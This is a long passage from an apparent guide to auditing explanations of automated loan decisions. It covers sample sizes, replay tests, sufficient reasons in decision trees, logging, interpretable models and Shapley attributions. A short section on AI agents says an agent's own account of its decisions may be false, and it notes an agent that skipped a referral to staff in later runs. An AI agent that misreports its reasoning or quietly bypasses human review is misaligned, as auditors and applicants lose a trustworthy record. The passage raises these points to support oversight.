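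According to Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, even a well-meaning provider's explanations can be uninformative if the model might be arbitrarily complex. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some possible behaviour of the model on other cases. No finite number of SHAP values passes this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, but SHAP values do pass if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. The test is demanding because it requires certainty, while auditors usually settle for high probability. Günther and colleagues also say that explanations remain useful for exploring data and debugging. An auditor can apply their result by asking the lender to document a limit on the model's complexity, such as the maximum depth of its trees, and then checking it.

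*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) finds that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors are of limited value to applicants who want to contest a decision.

### Safeguards against selected explanations

Companies can produce explanations that mislead an auditor, so the auditor should control as much of the test as possible. The first step is for the lender to freeze the system by handing over a copy of the model, its settings, the reference data and the explanation software before it learns which decisions the auditor will check. If the lender won't share the model, it can supply a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. *ExpProof* (2025) goes further and describes a cryptographic way to prove that a company used the same confidential model and settings throughout and calculated its explanations correctly. This does not help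 if the model itself is corrupt.

The auditor, not the lender, should then draw the sample from a complete list of decisions. Comparing the list with application numbers or the count of letters sent can reveal missing cases. The auditor should also keep the selection secret for as long as possible. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators were using to find scam advertisements and removed the advertisements those searches would find.

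Their solution is to have the company answer a large set of cases and commit to the answers, after which the auditor retrieves a random subset without revealing which cases are in it. They designed this for fairness audits, but a lender could commit to a large batch of explanations in the same way. The auditor can also include check cases whose correct answers are already known, such as letters obtained directly from applicants. If the company has altered m of n answers, and each of k check cases has a probability q of going unrecognised, the auditor detects the alteration with probability

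1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 5% of answers altered and q at 0.8, 5 check cases give an 18% chance of detection and 50 give 87%.

The auditor should also recompute the explanations independently. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* allows auditors to verify evidence the company has prepared, which is efficient for large audits, but notes that direct testing offers better protection against rubber-stamping. Recomputing them may take less computation than theory suggests. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a worst-case guarantee for one dataset required about 100 billion samples per explanation, but about 1,000 were enough in practice.

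Some of these checks should cover features that the letter doesn't mention, or the audit would miss the utilisation left out of the two-reason letter. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that, for language models, a small share of checks chosen regardless of the reported reasons removes the incentive to leave factors out.

### How many decisions to check

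Before drawing a sample, the auditor has to decide what counts as a mismatch. The two-reason letter passes if a mismatch means only naming a feature that added no points, but it fails if leaving out a mark whose removal alone would have reversed the decision also counts.

If a share p of all letters are mismatches, the probability that n randomly drawn letters contain none is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5%, this is 5.1% with 58 letters and 4.8% with 59. An auditor who finds no mismatch in 59 letters can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the mismatch rate is below 5%. To say that the rate is below 1%, the auditor needs 299 letters without a mismatch, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of letters needed.

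The confidence level means that a lender with a mismatch rate of 5% or more would pass this test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular lender's rate is low. The result applies only to the list that the auditor sampled from, so it doesn't cover letters from a later version of the model.

These numbers are far smaller than those of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, and they don't grow with the number of features, because an auditor who can rerun the model can judge each letter separately, while an auditor without access to it has to wait for enough similar cases. For complex models, judging a single letter can still be difficult, because tests of faithfulness may give conflicting results.

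If 1 of the 59 letters is a mismatch, the auditor can only claim that the mismatch rate is below about 7.8%. To allow for one mismatch and still claim a rate below 5%, the auditor has to decide in advance to check 93 letters. If the auditor instead checks 59 letters and adds another 34 only after finding exactly one mismatch, a lender with a 5% mismatch rate would pass about 7.5% of the time.

### Which decisions to check

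A simple random sample may include very few of the cases that matter most. Stratifying means dividing the list into categories and drawing a random sample from each.

The auditor can divide the sample by outcome. If the lender approves 80% of applications, 59 random decisions will include only about 12 refusals. Finding no mismatch in 12 refusal letters supports only a mismatch rate below about 22%. The auditor should draw 59 refusals, plus some approvals to check whether anyone got a loan despite having the same marks against them that a refusal letter cites.

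Dividing the cases by group, such as age or sex, can also reveal errors that the overall mismatch rate hides. If a group makes up 4% of refused applicants, every letter to its members could be wrong while the overall rate stays below 5%. Small groups also made manipulation harder to detect in experiments by Godinot and colleagues. In a dataset where the smaller group made up about 8% of cases, the chance of detection remained very low even with 50 check cases.

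Distance from the threshold matters because the same method of choosing reasons can work for one score and fail for another. Under the lender's rules, a refused applicant can score only 6.5, 7 or 9.5. Suppose the lender splits the joint points into 2 and 2 and always gives the two largest reasons. One of those reasons will be high utilisation or short history at 6.5 or 7, but neither will appear at 9.5, as in the two-reason letter. If 3% of refused applicants score 9.5, a random sample of 59 refusals has about a 17% chance of including none of them.

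To claim a rate below 5% for each category separately, the auditor needs 59 letters without a mismatch from each, or nearly all of the letters in a very small category. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor then needs to weight each category by its share of refusals. For example, if the auditor found mismatches in all of 100 letters at 9.5 and in none of 100 others, the unweighted rate would be 50%. With the 9.5 cases making up 3% of refusals, the weighted estimate would be 3%.

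## Retracing how a decision was made

For each decision in the sample, the auditor uses the lender's records to rebuild the decision path, from the data that arrived on the day to the letter that went out. Here is the declined applicant's, with invented raw figures and cut-offs:

| Step | What the records show | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Input data | 82% of card limits used, 14 months of history, one missed payment, 6 recent inquiries | The credit agency's copy for that date has the same figures |
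| Preprocessing | Over 75% counts as high, under 24 months as short, 5 or more inquiries as many | These cut-offs produce all four marks |
| Model version | Version number and digital fingerprint | The stored file has the same fingerprint |
| Score | 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 9.5 | The stored model returns 9.5 |
| Threshold | Decline above 6 | The limit was 6 on that day |
| Rules outside the model | None triggered | The log covers every rule then in force |
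| Human steps | An employee confirmed the refusal | Who it was, when, and what they could see |
| Notice | Missed payment, recent inquiries | The lender's software selects these two reasons |

The auditor needs all of this as it stood on the day of the decision. Card balances change every month, and a new credit report might show that she now uses 60% of her limits. The model would then return 5.5 and an approval, and the auditor would mistake a correctly calculated refusal for an error. So the lender has to keep the report it used or be able to get the same one again from the credit agency.

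This file is in order up to the refusal. The problem is in the last row, where the software split the 4 joint points in two and so left utilisation and history out of the letter.

### The replay test

To replay a decision, the auditor runs the logged inputs through the stored model and checks that it returns the logged result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes this from asking a model for a rationale afterwards, which can't confirm the original result. The lender's model only adds up points, so its score should match exactly. More complex models can give slightly different results on different hardware, so the auditor should decide beforehand how large a difference to accept.

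| What happens in the replay | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The model can't run because an input or the model version is missing | Nobody can verify an explanation of this decision |
| The score is 7 instead of 9.5 | The missing 2.5 points match the inquiries, so the lender may have changed how it counts them or logged the wrong number |
| Most scores in the sample differ from the log | The stored model is probably not the one that made the decisions |
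| The score is 9.5, but the log shows an approval | The threshold was different, or a rule or an employee overrode the score |
| Repeated replays give different scores | The model has a random element that the lender didn't record |

A replay can succeed even if the logged data were wrong. It can also succeed if the lender altered the log and the model together, so the auditor still needs the frozen copy of the system and the letters obtained directly from applicants.

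### Following one decision tree

A decision tree is a model that works through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question. The lender could replace its points table with this tree, which makes the same decision for every applicant:

1. Is card utilisation high? If not, approve.
2. Is the credit history short? If not, approve.
3. Is there a missed payment? If so, decline.
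4. Are there many recent inquiries? If so, decline. If not, approve.

The declined applicant's path ends at question 3, after high utilisation, a short history and a missed payment, so it is short enough to read out over the phone.

A man with the same record but no missed payment scores 6.5 under the points table, and the tree declines him at question 4. His path is high utilisation, short history, no missed payment and many inquiries. A letter copied from this path would list his clean payment record among the reasons for refusing him. The path records the steps correctly, but the missed-payment step made no difference, because the lender would also have refused him if he had missed a payment.

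A sufficient reason leaves out such steps. It is a set of facts about a case that guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and no fact can be removed without losing that guarantee. To find one, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, start with the facts on the path and drop them one at a time, checking whether the tree now has an open route to a different decision. If it does, they put the fact back. Dropping the man's clean payment record opens only another route to refusal, so it stays out. Dropping any of the other three facts opens a route to approval, so those three are his sufficient reason.

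Redundant paths, which test at least one feature that isn't needed to guarantee the result, are common. Izza and colleagues trained a tree on lending data with software intended to produce interpretable trees, and 73% of its 23 paths were redundant. On those paths, an average of 25% of the features were unnecessary. In published trees that other researchers had optimised to be small, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One path tested five features when two would have guaranteed the result.

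Izza and colleagues also prove that the redundancy has no upper limit. Suppose any one of m warning signs is enough for a refusal. Any tree that gets every case right must have a path on which the first m − 1 signs checked are absent and the last is present. That last fact alone guarantees the refusal, so the other m − 1 are redundant.

A decision can also have several sufficient reasons. The declined applicant has two, because high utilisation and a short history, combined with either the missed payment or the inquiries, guarantee a refusal. Her path contains the missed payment only because that question comes first. If the lender swapped questions 3 and 4, every decision would stay the same, but her path would contain the inquiries instead.

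*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that the number of sufficient reasons for one decision can grow exponentially even in a single tree, and concludes that giving just one is not informative enough. It is more practical to work out which features appear in all, some or none of these reasons. For the declined applicant, utilisation and history appear in both sufficient reasons, and these are the two features missing from the lender's letter.

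The auditor can check sufficient reasons against the minimal sets of features whose change would reverse the decision. Izza and colleagues show that each sufficient reason contains at least one feature from every such set, and that dropping any feature from the reason would miss one of the sets. For this applicant, the sets are utilisation alone, history alone, and the missed payment together with the inquiries. She therefore has two sufficient reasons: utilisation and history with the missed payment, and utilisation and history with the inquiries.

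### Following hundreds of trees

Many models combine a large number of decision trees. A random forest trains each tree on a different part of the data and returns the decision that most of the trees reach. An auditor can record the path through every tree, just as with a single tree. But in a forest of 500 trees with up to 8 questions each, the record of one loan decision could contain 4,000 answers. The record would be complete, but no applicant or loan officer could read it as a reason. It also wouldn't show which answers mattered, since changing one tree's result usually doesn't change the majority.

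Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, call the combined paths of all the trees on the winning side the "direct reason", and find that it can be quite large. Shorter reasons exist but are harder to compute. No known method is fast in every case even for checking whether a given set of facts guarantees a forest's decision. In tests on 15 datasets, general-purpose logic solvers usually found a sufficient reason quickly. But with 250 cases per dataset and a limit of ten minutes per case, Audemard and colleagues found the shortest one for only 10 cases, all in the same dataset.

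As a compromise, they propose a set of facts that fixes the result of each tree in a majority of the forest. This set is fast to compute, but it can include irrelevant facts, because the forest may reach the same decision with a different majority of trees. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes how optimisation solvers can find sufficient reasons for boosted trees, another common type of ensemble, which adds up the outputs of its trees.

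More recent work can list all the sufficient reasons for a decision in some forests. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) does this for 19 datasets. The average number of reasons per decision ranged from 1, in a forest of 100 trees, to 761, in a forest of 16 trees and 34 features. A lender with 761 correct reasons can give whichever suits it, so the auditor should ask for the rule it uses to choose.

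### Rules and inputs outside the model

Suppose a third applicant has only the missed payment and the inquiries. She scores 5.5, which is below the limit, but a supplier's fraud check marks her as high risk, and the lender refuses anyone with that mark. A feature attribution for the model would divide the 5.5 points between the missed payment and the inquiries, so a letter based on it would give two reasons that had nothing to do with the refusal. The decision path shows that the fraud rule overrode the score. An attribution could show this too, but only if someone calculated it for the whole process instead of the model alone.

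However, the auditor may not be able to trace the decision back past the fraud mark. If the supplier won't disclose how it calculates the mark, the lender can tell the applicant that the mark decided her case but not what in her data led to it. The auditor should report this as a gap in the explanation, even if the lender's own records are perfect.

A decision path also doesn't explain why a rule or weight exists. The first applicant's path shows that high utilisation and a short history added 4 points and that the limit was 6, but not why the lender chose those numbers. To find out, the auditor needs the development file, including the past loans used to set the weights and the minutes of the meeting that approved the limit. If a computer derived the weights, the file may show only that they fitted past cases well, and the pattern could be accidental. A neural network's path is even less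 informative because it consists of a vast number of multiplications.

### When another organisation has the records

*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, November 2026) describes automated decisions as chains of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions, often under the control of different organisations. The organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence to do so. Companies that connect to an outside AI service tend to log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, thresholds or later processing. If the supplier has since updated or replaced the model, it can be impossible to establish which version produced a disputed result.

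An auditor can add a column to the lender's decision path showing who holds each record and whether the lender has a contractual right to it. The auditor should test that right by having the lender request the records for a few sampled decisions, because the supplier may not have kept records that the contract requires. At a minimum, the lender needs a version number with every result and notice of any changes. If the supplier won't hand over an old model, it could keep a copy and replay decisions while the auditor watches.

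### What the logs have to contain

*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) proposes recording an input identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold and the final result for each prediction. A reviewer needs the threshold because they have to reconstruct the policy applied as well as the score. For the replay test, the identifier must lead to a stored copy of the input. The lender also has to log outside rules, human steps and the letter.

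Two tests from 2026 suggest that better records make a large difference, although in both tests the system's designers were testing their own record format. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for AI agents, lists six questions an auditor might ask about a decision. The system's full decision record contained answers to all six, while an ordinary log of accepted and rejected actions contained answers to two. The log didn't show, for example, which alternatives had been available.

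*Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) examines how the organisation of records affects an audit. A language model acting as auditor searched the records of 44 runs in which AI agents had developed financial strategies. When the files were linked stage by stage, it found all the evidence requested, and all 44 runs could be replayed. When the same files were not linked, it found 43.2% of the evidence, and when it had only the final files, it found 27.6%. None of the runs could be replayed in either of these cases. A lender that has saved everything may therefore fail the replay test if nobody can tell which files belong to which decision.

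Ordinary software logs often contain little of this. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine-learning projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of 340 sampled logging commands, 73.2% recorded no metric, only general information such as debugging messages. The study also found that developers did not routinely log explanation values, such as those from SHAP. A bank's production system may keep far better records than these public projects, but an auditor shouldn't assume that it does.

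From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk credit-scoring systems to log events automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. An applicant who complains seven months after a decision could find the evidence gone, unless financial law requires the lender to keep it longer. Two technical standards are meant to specify the details, but *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that neither was final.

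Logs must also be protected from later changes. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a US rule for securities brokers as a model. Brokers must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or keep an audit trail from which they can recreate any record that someone alters or deletes.

### When AI agents take some of the steps

A lender might use an AI agent (a language model that can use other software) to collect an applicant's documents and recommend a decision. The replay test is harder to apply here because the agent may act differently each time. Ren and colleagues report that in one study, leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs 50% to 96% of the time. Some small models repeated their decisions almost every time, but they were right in only 20% to 42% of cases.

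An automated agent can reach the same decision through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), an agent handled a faulty trading record three times and quarantined it each time, but it referred the case to a person only in the first run. If a lender says that its agent refers difficult applications to staff, the auditor has to check the recorded steps, because the final decisions could be identical whether or not the agent made those referrals.

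The auditor also needs to know what the agent had stored from earlier work. Ren and colleagues give a fictional example in which a trading agent reads a falsified headline on day 1, stores the belief that a company's outlook is good, and buys its shares on days 3 and 5. The log for day 5 explains the purchase only if it shows which stored belief the agent used and when it formed that belief. The auditor can't rely on the agent's own account, which may be false, or on a log that the agent can rewrite. None of the research systems that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a decision.

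Lenders can reduce the problem by limiting what the agent decides. In *Reliable Before Profitable*, the 44 successful replays reused the language model's saved proposals and reran only the fixed steps around them. A lender could similarly let an agent gather the documents but use the points table for the scoring. The auditor would check the data the agent recorded against the original documents, then rerun the calculation, which should give exactly 9.5.

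## Models that are meant to be readable as they stand

An auditor can recalculate the declined applicant's score of 9.5 by hand, because the lender's model is a short table of points. Lenders also describe much larger models as interpretable, and an auditor shouldn't accept that label without testing it. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) noted in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers often call a whole class of models interpretable without asking whether every model in it is equally interpretable.

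### How to read the common types

A scorecard adds up points, so the reasons for a high score are the lines that added points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a scorecard that a computer derived from criminal records. Four of its five lines add 1 point each, and the fifth subtracts 1 point if the person was 40 or older at release. A score of 1 means a 50% risk of arrest within three years of release, and a score of 2 means a 73.1% risk.

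Logistic regression also adds up weighted features, but the weights needn't be whole numbers, and the total is the logarithm of the odds:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₘxₘ

Here p is the probability of an outcome such as default, and each feature x contributes its value times its weight b. Rudin's scorecard has the same form. Its log-odds equal the score minus 1, so each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The effect on the probability depends on the starting score. An extra point raises the probability by 23 percentage points from a score of 1, but by only 7 from a score of 3.

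A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits a case decides it. Rudin's example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, then for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, then for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. The reason for a predicted arrest is the rule that fitted, and the reason for predicting no arrest is that no rule fitted. In a small decision tree, such as the lender's four questions, the reason is the path of answers that led to the decision, leaving out any redundant steps.

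A generalised additive model replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature:

score = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

The lender's table treats every utilisation above 75% alike, but a curve could add 1 point at 60% and 3 points at 90%. To explain a decision, the reader looks up the height of each curve at the applicant's value. The best-known model of this type is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds its curves from many small decision trees. It can also include terms for pairs of features, which the reader looks up on a two-way chart. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) points out that the contributions are exact because the prediction is the sum of these terms.

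### What a plain scorecard leaves out

A scorecard with one line per feature cannot reproduce the lender's scores. The lender gives no points for high utilisation alone or short history alone, so each of those lines would have to be worth 0. The two together would then also add 0, but they should add 4. Making each line worth 2 points would give the declined applicant the right total, but would give 2 points too many to everyone with only one of the two. The lender's table avoids this with a single line for the pair.

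A plain scorecard can nevertheless decline exactly the same people as the lender's table. One such scorecard gives 3 points each for high utilisation and short history, 1 each for the missed payment and the inquiries, and declines anyone above 6. Its largest reasons for refusing this applicant are utilisation and history, which her letter left out. An auditor therefore can't treat a readable model as an account of the real one just because their decisions match.

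Even the match in decisions depends on the limit. If the lender lowered its limit to 3.5, it would decline anyone with both high utilisation and a short history, or with both a missed payment and many inquiries, but it would still approve someone with one mark from each pair. No plain scorecard can do this, because its four weights would have to add up to more than twice its limit to decline both pairs, but to at most twice its limit to approve the mixed cases.

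Letting a model use pairs of features can greatly reduce its error on real data. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained EBMs to predict bike rentals from features such as the weather and the time. The typical error was 99.8 with single-feature curves and 49.4 when the model could also use pairs.

### Testing whether someone can read it

The auditor should give the printed model to a trained reader who didn't build it, without the software, and set tasks like these:

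| Task | Correct answer for the lender's table |
|---|---|
| Calculate the score of someone with every mark except the missed payment | 6.5, declined |
| A man has high utilisation, a long history and a missed payment. What changes if his utilisation falls? | Nothing, his score stays at 3 |
| What does "many recent inquiries" mean, and where does the figure come from? | 5 or more, from the credit agency's record |

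The auditor should draw the cases from the audit sample and decide beforehand how many answers must be right. For curves, the reader needs a table of values, since nobody can read a precise number off a plot.

The criterion also has to specify the reader. According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, business and legal staff could probably use small optimised trees and rule lists directly, while only advanced technical staff can follow some constrained neural networks. Explainable boosting machines fall in between. The time available matters too. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance* limited rule-based models for injured children to fewer than 10 steps so that doctors could apply them on the spot.

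Some models that researchers classify as interpretable would fail the first task. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes k-nearest neighbours as interpretable. This method predicts an applicant's outcome from the most similar past cases. It is easy to describe, but doing it by hand could mean comparing the applicant with thousands of earlier borrowers.

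### How a readable model becomes unreadable

The simplest way for such a model to become hard to read is by growing. By default, the EBM software that Koike used includes up to five pairs per feature, so a model with 20 features can have 20 curves and 100 pair charts, with each feature appearing in 11 terms on average. A reader could still add up 120 numbers to explain one decision, but would struggle to predict what happens when utilisation falls. Koike adds that the curves and charts are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. His alternative restricts each pair's effect to one smooth hill or dip. With 15 of these, the error on the bike data was 66.0, so the simpler shapes lost some of the accuracy that pairs had gained.

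Correlated features can have weights with misleading signs. Suppose a model adds 5 risk points for high utilisation and subtracts 3 for a high card balance. The two usually rise together, so the net 2 points may predict default well, but the −3 suggests that owing more makes a borrower safer. An auditor can ask the lender to refit the model on several random halves of its data. If the signs flip, the separate weights have no dependable meaning. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes treating such features as a group. Here, the two features would become a single reason, card debt, worth 2 points.

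A short model is also unreadable if nobody can say what its inputs mean. A line such as "component 7 above 0.4" would pass the calculation test, but a reader wouldn't know what component 7 stands for. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a neural network as interpretable with the help of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first one's internal numbers as features that are mostly zero. The resulting model was more accurate than standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested. Before accepting that it is readable, an auditor would ask what each learned feature means and check the answer against cases where the feature is active and cases where it isn't.

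Sometimes the unreadable part is another model. Suppose the lender replaced its inquiries line with a supplier's behaviour score, which adds 2.5 points when it is above 0.8. A reader could still calculate the total of 9.5, but as with the supplier's fraud check, nobody at the lender could say what the score was based on. The auditor should test the supplier's model too, or limit any finding of interpretability to the part the lender built.

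A readable rule can still be wrong. *FlagGAM* (2026), which describes a way to learn such rules, warns that they may reflect bias or quirks of measurement and that nobody should treat them as causal thresholds without checking. If a computer set the lender's cut-off at five inquiries, it doesn't follow that a fifth inquiry makes anyone less likely to repay.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

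Rudin argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, which are models that are too complicated to understand or that a company keeps secret. She mainly disputes the belief that accuracy requires complexity. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions far more than changing the algorithm did.

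Rudin also argues that post-hoc explanations must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that was right about every case would be a copy of the model, and nobody would need the original. An approximation can also match the model's predictions while using different features. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores from COMPAS, a program that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend only on things correlated with race, such as age and criminal history.

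Even an accurate explanation can leave out too much. The regions highlighted to explain an image classifier's output may look the same for "husky" as for "flute". Black boxes are also hard to combine with outside information. COMPAS does not count the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. Finally, complicated systems make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that the three-rule list above is about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

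The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against a simplified model of the whole black box and weaker against a narrow statement about one case. A counterfactual such as "With lower card utilisation, you would have got the loan" can be completely true of a model that nobody understands, and an auditor can confirm it with one query. Rudin objects that the smallest change needed may differ from person to person and that such statements leave out facts that aren't in the database. Those are good reasons to want more than a counterfactual, but they don't make it inaccurate.

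*No silver bullet* counters that interpretable models also need computed explanations, because the reasons people read off trees and rule lists can include unnecessary conditions, as in the lender's tree. But software can remove these conditions very efficiently, so the argument supports checking readable models more than using black boxes.

A more serious objection, made in *Interpretable machine learning for genomics*, is that readable models cannot adequately capture many real problems. The paper cites an argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a black box, but accepted that one might exist. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much accuracy a readable model loses, which researchers can measure.

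### How much accuracy a readable model costs

For data in tables, the most useful comparison is TabArena, a public benchmark. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and tested each model many times. For yes-or-no outcomes they report the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. These are the results after tuning and combining several versions of each model:

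| Dataset | Linear or logistic | EBM | Best single type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (AUC) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| "Is this a good customer" (AUC) | 0.736 | 0.748 | 0.748 (the EBM) |
| Customers leaving a company (AUC) | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.931 |
| Noise from an aerofoil (typical error, lower is better) | 4.743 | 1.935 | 1.074 |

On credit card defaults, the EBM scored 0.784 and the best model 0.788. The gaps on the first two datasets are smaller than the uncertainty of about 0.02, so they may be due to chance. The EBM clearly did worse on the aerofoil dataset. The likely explanation, given in *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), is that additive models do worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together.

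Opaque models have improved since then. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce a late-2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax*. In it, the EBM has a rating of 1,254, compared with 988 for linear models and 1,359 for XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many trees. The highest rating, 1,957, belongs to a tabular foundation model, a large network trained on many other tables. To make a prediction for a new table, it takes in past cases from that table together with the new case. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) describes a newer leaderboard in which the top model is rated about 40 points higher.

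These are Elo ratings, as used in chess, and the gaps between them convert into expected wins. XGBoost should beat the EBM on about 65% of datasets, and the top foundation model should beat it on about 98%. A win can be tiny, so Cheng and colleagues also report how much lower the best model's error is on each dataset. On average it is 21% lower than the EBM's, 18% lower than XGBoost's and 34% lower than a linear model's. On credit card defaults in 2025 it was only about 2% lower than the EBM's, so the average is a poor guide to how much accuracy one lender would lose by using an EBM.

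These figures may slightly overstate how well readable models perform. Erickson and colleagues improve every trainable model by averaging several copies, and an average of many EBMs is harder to read than a single EBM.

Other recent results vary just as much. *TabTune* (2025) found foundation models typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than combinations of trees such as XGBoost. For heart-disease screening based on survey answers, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.8430 for both an EBM and XGBoost, and 0.8440 for a foundation model. The 0.001 difference is below the study's preset threshold of 0.005 for a difference that matters. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while the foundation model took about 19 minutes.

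It is hard to predict which readable model will work best. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the leaders at predicting quantities, but no method was consistently best at predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and the characteristics of the data gave little indication of which method would do best. Methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

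For images and free text, no model that a person can read as it stands comes close to the accuracy of a deep neural network. A scorecard needs features with stable meanings, and a single pixel has none, since the same tumour can appear anywhere in a scan. Words have meanings, but these change with context and order. TabArena leaves out images and free text. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into these networks.

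A lender can use an opaque model and still keep its decisions readable if the model only extracts facts that staff can check, such as an applicant's monthly income from her bank statements, and a scorecard then uses those facts to decide. If the model instead produced a "financial reliability score" of 0.63, nobody could check it against the same documents.

### When to ask why the lender did not use a readable model

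None of the laws described earlier requires a lender to use a readable model, so an auditor can't fail a lender for choosing a black box unless the audit criteria forbid it. Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An auditor can reasonably ask for that comparison whenever the data are in a table, the features have clear meanings and a wrong decision would seriously affect someone. Loan refusals usually meet all three conditions.

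The lender should have decided in advance how large a difference would matter, and tested all the models on the same recent loans. Comparing its model with logistic regression alone isn't enough. On the dataset about departing customers, using a readable model lowered AUC by 0.115 with logistic regression but by only 0.007 with an EBM. Since no readable method is reliably best for yes-or-no decisions, the lender should have tried several, including one that uses pairs of features, and tuned them as carefully as its own model.

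The lender should also express the difference in loans, such as how many more borrowers would default if it used the readable model to approve the same number of applicants. If the black box prevents many defaults, the lender has a good reason to use it, and the auditor can then test its post-hoc explanations. If the difference is negligible, or the lender never measured it, the auditor should report that the lender has made its decisions harder to explain without showing any benefit.

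## How feature attributions are calculated

A lender whose model nobody can interpret still has to choose reasons for its refusal letters, and it will often use feature attributions to choose them. The lender's points table can be explained without these methods, but it is useful for testing them because anyone can compare their output with the table's rules.

### The Shapley formula

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players when each player's value depends on who else is playing. For a refused loan, the features are the players, and the winnings are the gap between the applicant's score and the reference's, here 9.5 − 0. Feature k receives

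φₖ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features other than k, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the score of an invented applicant who has the declined applicant's values for the features in S and the reference's values for the rest. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature k also switches to the declined applicant's value. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S switch before k if the features switch one at a time in random order.

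The calculation for high card utilisation looks like this:

| Marks already switched on | Rise in score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Three other sets without a short history | 0 | 1/12 each | 0 |
| Short history | 4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Short history, missed payment | 4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Short history, inquiries | 4 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| All three | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |

The products add up to 2. By the same calculation, short history also gets 2. The missed payment adds 3 and the inquiries add 2.5 regardless of which other features have switched, so those are their attributions. The four attributions sum to 9.5.

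If the two largest values are picked, the notice leaves out utilisation and history, even though removing high utilisation alone lowers the score by 4, more than removing either stated reason. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that lenders should rank reasons by single removals instead. If either high utilisation or a short history were enough on its own to trigger the 4 points, removing only one would change nothing, and a ranking by single removals would give both a zero.

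According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), Shapley values are the only attributions with all four of these properties. The attributions add up to the gap. Features with identical effects get equal attributions. A feature that never changes the output gets zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs. None of these properties guarantees that the largest attribution goes to the feature whose change would help the applicant most.

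### SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and integrated gradients

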